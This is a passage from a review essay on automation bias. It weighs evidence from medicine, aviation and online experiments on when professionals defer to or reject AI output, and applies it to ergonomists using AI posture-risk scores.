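The finding that the software is easy to use isn't reassuring either. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI assistant for literature reviews that makes users stop at checkpoints to inspect its work. After a short session, 22 of the 63 participants gave a 4 or 5 for their trust in AI summaries they had not checked. They also rated the assistant's usability well. The study concludes that a good usability score is not evidence that people oversee the output properly, and suggests that fluent, well-organised output may make checking feel less necessary.

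How much people say they trust an AI is somewhat useful for predicting whether they will rely on it too much or too little. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users rated their trust in an AI adviser as they worked, and the researchers compared each rating with the user's next decision. As trust rose, over-reliance increased (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task) and under-reliance decreased (−0.74 to −0.90). These correlations are between averages for each level of trust, which removes most of the variation, so trust would predict one person's next decision much less well. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people with more favourable attitudes to AI were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions. A sceptical ergonomist is therefore probably somewhat less likely than an enthusiast to accept a wrong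 score, and somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

Surveys of the wider safety profession don't measure behaviour either. In one by Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells safety software, and the National Safety Council in the United States, more than 80% of safety professionals said their organisations were ready to adopt AI, and 90% had at least one concern about it. *Limits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence Use in Ergonomics* (dos Anjos, Soares and colleagues, 2026) argues that the apparent objectivity of AI output could turn the ergonomist from an interpreter of work into a "validator of system-generated metrics". The paper is theoretical and has no data on how often this happens.

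### Early research in aviation

Experiments on automation bias began with cockpit automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI in pathology, credits the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka with introducing the concept. In their simulated flight tasks, people with an automated aid missed events it failed to report and followed its wrong prompts even when other instruments contradicted them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' explanation that automated cues seemed to make people less likely to look for other information or to think in depth about all the information they had.

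Ergonomists, like pilots, can check automated output against other evidence, in their case the video and tape measurements. The aviation research suggests that having such evidence available isn't enough to prevent automation bias. That finding may apply less to ergonomists, because they can pause the video, while pilots have to check their instruments as they fly.

Some evidence also comes from real work. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians caught most of the errors, but they accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases ended in unnecessary drug treatment.

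### Radiologists who saw wrong suggestions

The experiment most like ergonomic scoring concerns mammograms. Radiologists classify these X-ray images of the breast with BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher categories generally mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. Like ergonomists, they look at an image and choose a ranked category that leads to an action. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

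| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. In ergonomics, that error would mean redesigning a job that didn't need it.

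The figures of about 80% are the radiologists' accuracy with correct suggestions, not their accuracy without AI. Correct suggestions probably helped them with some images they would otherwise have got wrong, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. These two effects can't be separated because the comparison doesn't include unaided readings.

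*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives further reasons not to apply the percentages to clinics. The AI was a simulation, the readings had no consequences for patients, and 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make. The high error rate could make the percentages either too high or too low for clinics, though. A radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion every few images has more reason to become suspicious than one who sees one a month.

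Part of the effect may have little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert. A wrong score from a senior colleague might sway an ergonomist just as much, but a colleague can't score as many workstations as an AI system can.

A more recent experiment measured both how doctors rated cases and what they would do next. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented cases, each with a written description of the patient and imaging findings and an AI estimate of cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it, and each resident saw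 only one version of each case. Residents recommended the correct next step, such as a biopsy or routine follow-up, in 84.0% of cases with a suitable estimate and 67.3% with a wrong one. The share of correct BI-RADS ratings also fell, from 72.7% to 62.0%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Nearly all of the decline was among the ten early-stage residents, whose correct recommendations fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. The ten advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, went from 90.7% to 89.3%. In cancer cases, the early-stage residents' correct recommendations fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Such mistakes could delay a diagnosis in a real clinic.

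The residents also rated their confidence in each AI estimate from 1 to 5. Their median rating was 4 for the suitable estimates and 2 for the wrong ones, so they did notice a problem. The early-stage residents rated the wrong estimates 3, and their recommendations still got much worse. These group figures don't prove that any resident followed an estimate they distrusted, but they make it hard to assume that the doubts ergonomists expressed in interviews would protect them from following wrong scores.

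The study is limited because the residents read text instead of images, two radiologists decided the right answers, and each level had only ten people. It also had no cases without an AI estimate, so it has the same problem as the mammography experiment.

### Mistakes people would have made anyway

Someone who gives the same wrong answer as the software may not have deferred to it. Some cases are hard for both people and software, so a fair test needs an estimate of how many people would have made the same mistake unaided.

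*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 spoken consultations that thirteen family doctors in Spain held with simulated patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed likely diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the assistant ran out of the doctor's sight. When its leading suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, compared with 38.8% if they couldn't.

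The best estimate of the assistant's effect is 17 percentage points, whereas a study without the hidden suggestions could have put deference at 56%. The estimate is uncertain because the assistant was wrong in only 98 consultations. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 2.7 points to an increase of 36.8, which is compatible with anything from no deference to a serious problem.

The doctors still did better with the assistant overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in 74.6% of assisted consultations, compared with 62.3% of unassisted ones. For the first diagnosis alone, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant, and the doctors rated its usefulness 4.38 out of 5.

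The study may overstate this benefit. The researchers chose difficult cases and told the unassisted doctors not to look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. The study also reports a gain of 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and a loss of 8 on the easiest, but it defined difficulty by how badly the unassisted doctors had done on each case, with about three attempts per case. A case they got wrong by bad luck would count as hard, and the assisted doctors would look better on it even if the assistant had no effect.

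Another study that compared readers' performance with and without AI found that missing warnings did more harm than false ones. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted screening mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool had missed a cancer in 14 of the final 60 cases. On these, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

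On the 14 healthy cases with false alarms, the readers' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with the tool, although it had put three marks on the images. All three marks had fairly low suspicion scores, so the readers may have used the scores to decide that the case was harmless.

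The AI-assisted reading always came second, so practice might account for some of the gain in specificity, but it would not explain why sensitivity fell. Eye-tracking showed that the readers looked slightly less closely at the cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the whole fall, and ten readers are too few to estimate its size with confidence.

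In ergonomics, the equivalent of the missing mark is a body part that the report colours green, which the ergonomist may see no reason to check again. This would be especially concerning with the commercial lifting tool in *Evaluating the Accuracy of AI-Powered Ergonomic Assessments*, because its errors made lifts look safer than they were.

Researchers can also ask the same person for an answer before and after the AI's. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after they saw correct AI feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback. Students gained about as much from correct feedback (13.0) but lost twice as much from incorrect feedback (9.6). If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the average change for all participants is:

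change = 13.4 × p − 4.8 × (1 − p)

With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise by about 11.6 points on average, even though people would do worse on the 10% of cases it gets wrong. This estimate assumes that people react the same way however often the AI is wrong, which is doubtful. These participants also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them harder to sway than someone who sees the AI's answer at the start.

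*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review by Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that found the same pattern. Correct AI support greatly improved the professionals' decisions, but incorrect support lowered their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

### Physicians who could choose whether to use the advice

In most of these experiments, the AI's answer appeared whether or not participants wanted it. Ergonomists can often choose whether to open the software's report, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, gave participants a similar choice. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations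 alongside conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes two groups of physicians, one offered unaltered ChatGPT recommendations and the other offered recommendations that included errors. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with errors, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

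These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points. The trial is good evidence that optional advice can mislead people who know that AI makes mistakes. It had no group without ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the faulty advice left the physicians worse off than no advice.

### When professionals reject good advice

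Several studies have found the opposite problem, that professionals underuse automated advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomised 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a 2023 language model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

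The physicians had access to a model that performed better than they did, but they gained little from it. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. They may also have asked the model poor questions, and so may never have seen the good advice. The trial did not test either explanation, so it isn't clear how much of the lost benefit was due to under-reliance.

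*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how often cadets at the United States Military Academy and 1,592 members of the general public followed incorrect advice from an AI system and rejected correct advice. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets did so less often. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets were better at resisting bad advice but did not show a similar improvement in using good advice, so these may be separate skills. An ergonomist who often overrides the software isn't necessarily good at choosing when to do it. The study measured only commission errors, not how often people missed something because the AI had not mentioned it.

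Advice that is mostly right can also be worth having even if people sometimes defer to its errors. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had breast screening either with AI support or with the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which would suggest that screening had missed something, were no more common in the AI group. In a colonoscopy trial, doctors found a precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients with AI, compared with 40.4% without it.

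These results are consistent with the eye-tracking study. Readers who use the software can overlook more of the cancers it misses and still find more cancers in total, because it catches many that they would have missed. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how good the software is, and the large trials tested mature tools on a narrow detection task. No comparable trial in ergonomics has tested whether assessors who use AI scores identify more of the harmful jobs than assessors who don't.

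### How far the findings apply to ergonomists

Evidence on whether ergonomists defer to automated scores has to come from other professions, as it does for sonographers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during a live scan, so it relies on studies of mammography, chest X-rays and pathology. Using evidence from other professions is reasonable, because some pilots, radiologists and general physicians have deferred to wrong output, and it would be surprising if ergonomists never did. How often they defer is much harder to infer, because their work differs from medicine in ways that could raise or lower the rate.

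One difference is the form of the output. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a specific place the clinician can quickly inspect, and less when it offers a conclusion, because checking a conclusion can take as much reasoning as reaching it. No one has tested this hypothesis directly, but it fits ergonomic software well. If the overlay colours the trunk red, an ergonomist can compare it with the video in seconds, but checking the total score properly means filling in the worksheet again. If Sánchez is right, ergonomists will be better at catching a wrong trunk angle than a wrong total.

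REBA has 15 possible scores, so an ergonomist can move part of the way towards the software's number. Suppose an ergonomist would have rated a job 6, sees a 9 from the software and settles on 8. A study that counted only exact matches with the software would record no deference, even though the job has moved from medium to high risk. A shift from 4 to 7 would be larger but would leave the job at medium risk. BI-RADS has fewer categories, which leaves less room for compromise. The medical figures for following wrong advice could therefore understate how often ergonomists would shift their ratings, and they don't measure how often a shift would change what happens to the job.

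Slow feedback probably makes ergonomists more vulnerable to automation bias. A radiologist who dismisses a suspicious area may learn from a later scan or biopsy that it was cancer. A musculoskeletal disorder usually has several possible causes and can take years to develop, and by then the worker may have changed jobs. An ergonomist who accepts a falsely low score may never find out that it was wrong, and so has little chance to learn which scores to distrust.

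Slow feedback also limits how much ergonomists learn about their own mistakes. The advanced residents' training seems to have protected them in the breast-imaging study, but experience may protect ergonomists less. *Does Expertise Matter?* (2025) compared trained experts with non-experts who used Chile's official tool for assessing the risk of arm and hand injuries. Both groups had trouble identifying the work tasks, which is a basic step. The study did not involve AI, but someone unsure which tasks make up a job is poorly equipped to dispute a score for one of them.

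Ergonomists' work is less urgent than surgery, so they should have more time to replay the video, measure the reach again or go back to the workstation, but it would be unwise to assume that they will use it to check the risk scores. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of more than 12 minutes per case and other resources to consult, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure as ambiguous and suggests that its effect may depend on the task.

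A more promising protection is information the software doesn't have. In the mammography experiments, the person and the AI judged the same images. But an ergonomist who has visited the packing line has pushed the stuck box and heard from workers which part of the shift hurts most, so a score of 4 may look wrong to them straight away. An ergonomist who works only from uploaded videos doesn't have this extra information.

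Deference is harder to notice and study in ergonomics because there is no agreed right answer. Dratsch and colleagues could count wrong ratings because they had a correct category for each mammogram. Ergonomists often disagree about the same clip, as the human raters did in the study by Balogh and colleagues. If an ergonomist changes a 5 to a 9 after seeing the software's score, there may be no way to tell whether the change was an improvement.

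Researchers could partly solve this problem by building cases, as the breast-imaging study did. They could film jobs in which they had measured the weights and reaches, and ask a panel of ergonomists to agree on the scores. Some assessors would then see a correct AI score for each job, some a wrong one, and some none. The study would need the group without scores because, in the Spanish trial, more than a third of the diagnoses made by doctors who hadn't seen the AI's wrong suggestion matched it anyway.

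## Conditions that make deference more or less likely

The same ergonomist may check one AI score carefully and accept the next without replaying the video. This depends on the person, the working conditions and the tool, so a manager can often predict over-reliance. Researchers have studied most of these factors in other professions or with online participants, and some of their results conflict.

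### Why people stop checking

Researchers usually explain deference in terms of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which had usually been treated as separate problems. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines complacency as monitoring an automated system less often than one should and missing failures as a result. It arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

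Automation bias arises when people use a system's output as a shortcut, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, call a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention plays a central part in both automation bias and complacency. They found both in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate complacency.

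An ergonomist's attention could fail in two ways. They may read the score and use the time saved for the next job instead of replaying the clip. Or they may replay it already knowing that the tool gave a score of 9, and look for a bend that explains it. The eye-tracking study of mammogram readers is a reason to take the second possibility seriously, because those readers looked almost as often at the cancers the tool had missed and still caught far fewer of them.

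Accepting an AI risk score without checking it saves effort and usually does no harm, since the score is often about right. An ergonomist who skips the check therefore rarely sees evidence that skipping it was a mistake.

### How far a wrong number pulls an expert

The pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* measured both automation bias and anchoring in 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. This is much like scoring a posture, because the expert judges a picture by eye and gives a number, experts often disagree, and a threshold on the number determines what happens next. The threshold in this study was 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires.

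Each participant estimated 20 images alone. Two weeks later they estimated the same images with predictions from a working AI model. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI reduced the typical error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But harmful switches at the threshold outnumbered helpful ones. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, about 7%, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold followed a wrong prediction to the other side. In 29 cases, a correct prediction moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one.

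The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where a harmful switch was impossible because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among cases where such a switch was possible. According to the study, earlier work in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

To measure anchoring, researchers often use the weight of advice:

ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

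I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. An ergonomist who would have scored a job 5, sees a 9 and settles on 7 has a weight of (7 − 5) / (9 − 5) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The pathologists averaged 0.51 on a version of this measure that always stays between 0 and 1. A regression model gave a similar result:

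final estimate ≈ 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI prediction

The AI's number counted for nearly as much as the expert's own. According to research the study cites, people typically move only about 30% of the way toward another person's advice.

The experts could partly tell good predictions from bad ones. The AI's weight in the regression was 0.74 when its prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's own estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away, so the experts still gave considerable weight to predictions that were worse than their own estimates.

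These figures probably overstate the AI's influence somewhat, because no expert did a second round without it. People rarely give the same estimate twice, so an expert who said 24% the first time might say 27% two weeks later even without seeing the AI's estimate. The AI and the expert also base their estimates on the same cells, so a fresh unaided estimate would sometimes be closer to the AI's anyway. The sample was also small, and the screen showed explanatory material next to each prediction, which may have raised trust in it.

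If ergonomists gave an AI score as much weight as people did when assessing tissue slides, they would end up about halfway between their own rating and the software's. This is an extrapolation, but it suggests roughly how large an effect to look for.

### Experience and self-confidence

In the pathology study, participants with more experience relied less on the AI. The researchers sorted them into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 per band on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.18 from the lowest band to the highest. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the study provides little evidence about beginners.

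Other medical evidence also links experience to less deference. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their juniors. In the breast-imaging simulation, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues calculated an odds ratio of 0.09 for training level, so advanced residents' odds of error were about one-eleventh those of early-stage residents. They call for larger groups to confirm an effect that strong.

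*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* found the opposite in airport security, where certified screeners went along with an automated aid more than novices did. The screeners had a higher detection rate than the novices, and the aid didn't change it, so going along with the aid doesn't seem to have hurt them. This may be because people who are usually right will often agree with an aid that is usually right, without deferring to it. If so, the conflict with pathology comes partly from how deference is measured.

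Pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, by 0.08 per point. Average confidence also rose from 3.30 to 3.64 when the AI was present. Agreement with a computer probably feels like confirmation, so an assessor who is very sure of a score after seeing the software's may be sure only because the two scores match.

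Lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, because the reliance measure counts moves towards good and bad predictions alike. According to the study, experienced people risk neglecting accurate advice. The study didn't test whether the veterans were sceptical mainly of the bad predictions.

The ergonomist most likely to defer to an AI risk score is probably a novice using REBA, though this is an inference. Someone who has never scored a trunk bent to 45 degrees has no score of their own to compare with the software's. A veteran may instead overrule a correct score of 9 because the job has always looked fine to them. But an ergonomist with 20 years of experience assessing pallet work may still defer to the software when assessing an electronics bench for the first time.

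### Time pressure

With the countdown running, the pathologists' average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the AI's weight in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without, but the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. This suggests that time pressure may make such mistakes larger but not more frequent, though the researchers did not test the difference in size for significance because there were so few cases.

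Earlier research on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less. A ten-second timer also differs from the pressure of normal work, where pathologists feel rushed by the number of specimens waiting and ergonomists by the number of workstations on the list.

More time alone does not ensure better checking. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online participants check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. (This is the experiment in which people with favourable attitudes to AI corrected it less.) After adjustment for other factors, participants who spent longer accepted fewer wrong figures but also rejected more correct ones. Participants spent an average of 54 seconds on the wrong figures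 and 55 on the correct ones. This suggests that the wrong figures did not make people suspicious, since suspicion would probably have slowed them down.

An ergonomist who has to score 20 workstations before the shift ends may follow the software's risk scores more closely at the twentieth than at the first. No one has tested this, but a manager could check whether the ergonomist's final ratings are closer to the software's scores late in the day than early on, as long as the easy jobs don't all come last.

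### Workload and competing tasks

Even with plenty of time, an ergonomist can have too much to attend to. Parasuraman and Manzey's review links complacency specifically to situations where manual tasks draw attention away from the automated one.

Heavy workload may also stop people from noticing that a tool has changed. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* studied people who classified vessels with an automated aid and had no other task. It suggests that busier operators might stop tracking the aid's performance and rely on their earlier opinion of it, but the experiment could not test this hypothesis about workplaces. The effect would matter for any tool whose accuracy depends on its surroundings. For example, a product that scored well in spring may do badly after someone moves the camera, and a busy ergonomist would still rely on the opinion they formed in spring.

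A light workload gives no guarantee, however. The pathologists had one task and no interruptions, and they still moved towards wrong predictions.

On a site visit, the ergonomist may be filming, asking a worker about shoulder pain and measuring a reach while a supervisor wants to know when the line can restart. A score that appears on a tablet at that moment presumably gets little scrutiny. Reviewing it later at a desk removes these competing demands, but by then the ergonomist can no longer ask the worker to turn so the wrist is visible.

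### Difficult cases and scores that are hard to check

Some errors are much easier to catch than others. Beck and colleagues wrote the supposed AI suggestions themselves and planted several kinds of error in them. How well people caught each kind depended heavily on what they had to know to spot it.

| Planted error | Share of participants' checks that caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
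| Real number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the definition rules | 31% |

The rules were on the screen, so participants could in principle have caught every error. Another suggestion was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge of how companies report emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. The participants were not professionals, and a specialist would surely do better on the last two cases. Still, the pattern shows a limit to the attention account, because a person can examine a number closely and accept it because they don't understand the rule it breaks.

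An ergonomist would probably notice if the software drew a knee in the wrong place, but might not notice if it gave no points for a posture held longer than a minute, because the overlay doesn't show that error. This is an inference, but it suggests that a record full of corrected joint positions is weak evidence that anyone checks the rest of the worksheet.

Checking an output takes effort, even for someone who fully understands the rule. Liu and colleagues report that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify independently. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research suggesting that this is one reason automation bias appears in people with only a single task.

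People may also defer more when disagreeing with the software takes extra work. In a study by Beck and colleagues, half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections, so they let more wrong suggestions through but also changed fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others, a difference that disappeared after adjusting for other factors). The extra work seems to have discouraged both necessary and unnecessary corrections. That is harmless only if the unnecessary corrections it prevents are as common, and would do as much harm, as the errors it lets through. In ergonomics, missing a dangerous job usually does more harm than examining a safe one twice.

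The clearest example of a score that is hard to check is one for a wrist hidden behind a box, which the ergonomist can't see in the video any better than the software can. Checking the score means going back to the workstation or asking for another clip, whereas accepting it takes no effort. If the research on verification carries over to ergonomists, they will defer most to wrist scores, which were the least trustworthy in the camera studies.

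### What people learn from a tool's record

People monitor a reliable system less closely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which participants caught more of an aid's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they caught fewer than people who did the job manually.

A more accurate tool can be worth having even if ergonomists catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose that one tool gives a wrong score for 20 jobs in 100 and ergonomists catch 60% of the errors, so 8 get through. A better tool is wrong on only 5 jobs, but ergonomists check its scores less carefully and catch 20% of the errors, so 4 get through. The danger is that these 4 are concentrated in one kind of job, such as hand-intensive work, that nobody checks any more.

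The evidence is less consistent on whether a run of correct outputs at the start increases deference. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. They found no such effect in their own experiment. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the rest, and the two groups performed about equally well on the next seven. Three suggestions may be too few to form an opinion of a system, and people who don't notice early errors can't learn from them. The mammography experiment can't show whether early correct suggestions matter, because every radiologist saw the same ten correct suggestions first.

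People might also learn where a tool fails, which would be more useful than an overall impression. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors on easy and hard tasks affect people's willingness to use an AI. 577 US adults each saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

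Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which earned them 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Someone who thinks the tool will succeed with probability p should bid up to 50 × p cents, so the bid measures reliance.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid if success continued at the same rate |
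|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More failures lowered the bids only slightly. Under the simple assumption in the right-hand column, the tool's value fell by 20 cents between the first row and the last, but the bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants therefore undervalued the good tool far more than the bad one. They had to write their own instructions to the tool, so low bids may partly reflect doubts about their own skill.

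Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy tasks to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy-task failures and 25 cents after hard-task failures, a difference that was not statistically significant. An exploratory analysis found a difference among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only when they had seen five failures. The study measured willingness to use a tool, not whether people caught its mistakes. Participants also learned whether each attempt had succeeded, whereas ergonomists seldom get such clear feedback.

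If a tool scores trunk posture correctly but neck posture incorrectly, an ergonomist who responds mainly to how often it has been wrong overall would trust its neck scores too much and its trunk scores too little. Whether ergonomists do this is unknown. A manager can get some idea by asking them which body parts they would accept scores for without checking, and why. An answer like "It's usually pretty good" is worrying because it doesn't distinguish between body parts.

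### Personal accountability

The experiments give little support to the idea that making people answer for the result keeps them alert. Mosier and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios with opportunities for automation errors. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. However, the researchers found this pattern afterwards, and it may only mean that careful pilots also feel responsible.

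A small financial incentive also made no meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. Most people had no realistic chance of winning it, so a serious professional consequence might have more effect.

Accountability can also make people defer too little. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people identified blurred images, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. At the end, everyone had a short video call with the researcher, a stranger they would never meet again, to learn whether they had won a bonus that depended only on accuracy. Half of them also knew that the researcher would review how often they had switched and compare it with the average. This half switched less often than the others, by 4.5 percentage points, and their accuracy was 2.7 points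 lower. They had given up some correct answers to avoid looking dependent on a machine.

Deference therefore seems to depend partly on what people have to answer for. Almog's participants expected a review of their use of AI, and they used it less even when it was right. Accountability can also increase deference. Almog cites research suggesting that judges may follow an algorithm's recommendation partly because it protects them from blame if the decision turns out badly. An ergonomist whose manager questions every departure from the software's score would probably be tempted to follow it for the same reason. One whose colleagues joke about letting the computer do the work would probably override it too often, and neither kind of pressure gives an ergonomist a reason to measure the reach again.

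### Warning signs

The signs in the last column are inferred from the evidence, and each can have an innocent explanation. They are reasons to look more closely at a sample of assessments.

| Condition | Effect on deference | Strength of evidence | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little experience | Increases it | Moderate; consistent in medicine, opposite result in baggage screening | The assessor can't say what they would have scored without the software |
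| Confidence in one's own judgement | Slightly reduces it, perhaps for good scores too | Weak | Overrides come with no measurement or observation |
| Time pressure | Increases the pull of the score | Mixed | Ratings move closer to the software's as the day goes on |
| Competing tasks | Increases it | Moderate, from other fields | The assessor reads the score during the site visit and never replays the clip |
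| Errors that take expertise to spot | Increases acceptance of wrong scores | One large experiment with non-professionals | Corrections concern only visible faults, such as a misplaced joint |
| Effort to check or correct | Increases it | Moderate for checking, one experiment for correcting | Scores for hidden wrists go through without a second view |
| A reliable record | Increases it | Moderate overall, conflicting for early runs | Nobody can name a recent error by the tool |
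| Accountability | Depends on what the person must answer for | Mixed | Assessors talk about how an override will look, not whether it is right |

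## How scores can displace expert judgement in an organisation

An ergonomist can check every AI score carefully and still have little influence over which jobs a company changes, because other people may decide which tasks to film, which scores to act on and which jobs the ergonomist should visit. If they base these decisions on the score alone, the score displaces the ergonomist's judgement even though nobody has been careless. Companies relied on scores in similar ways before AI, so some of the most useful evidence predates AI scoring.

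### How ergonomists used scores before AI

Ergonomists use numbers to persuade people as well as to measure risk. *The Role of Data in the Daily Work of Canadian Ergonomists* (Neumann, Nagdee and colleagues, 2008) reports on interviews with 22 professionals. Most started by watching the work, talking to workers and taking photos or video. If the company already accepted that it had a problem, they often went straight on to a redesign. They tended to calculate the risk when someone needed convincing. One said that after seeing a worker pushing hard, they would measure the force only if the company doubted that it mattered.

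In such cases the ergonomist had judged the job before scoring it, and had chosen what to measure. One consultant with 20 years' experience called that choice the hardest part of the work. With AI scoring, the score may exist before the ergonomist has seen the job, and the product's designers have already chosen what it measures.

An AI risk score could weaken the ergonomist's position with managers. One interviewee said of some businesses that "if you don't have a number you don't have much". A manager in such a business may now have a number that indicates low risk, and an ergonomist who disagrees has to argue against the kind of evidence that used to help them. They usually can't overrule the manager. A low score also gives the manager a respectable reason not to spend money on the ergonomist's recommendations. Theberge and Neumann (2013), in *The Relative Role of Safety and Productivity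 in Canadian Ergonomists' Professional Practices*, analysed 21 interviews from the same research programme and found that money was a major factor in whether companies carried out recommendations.

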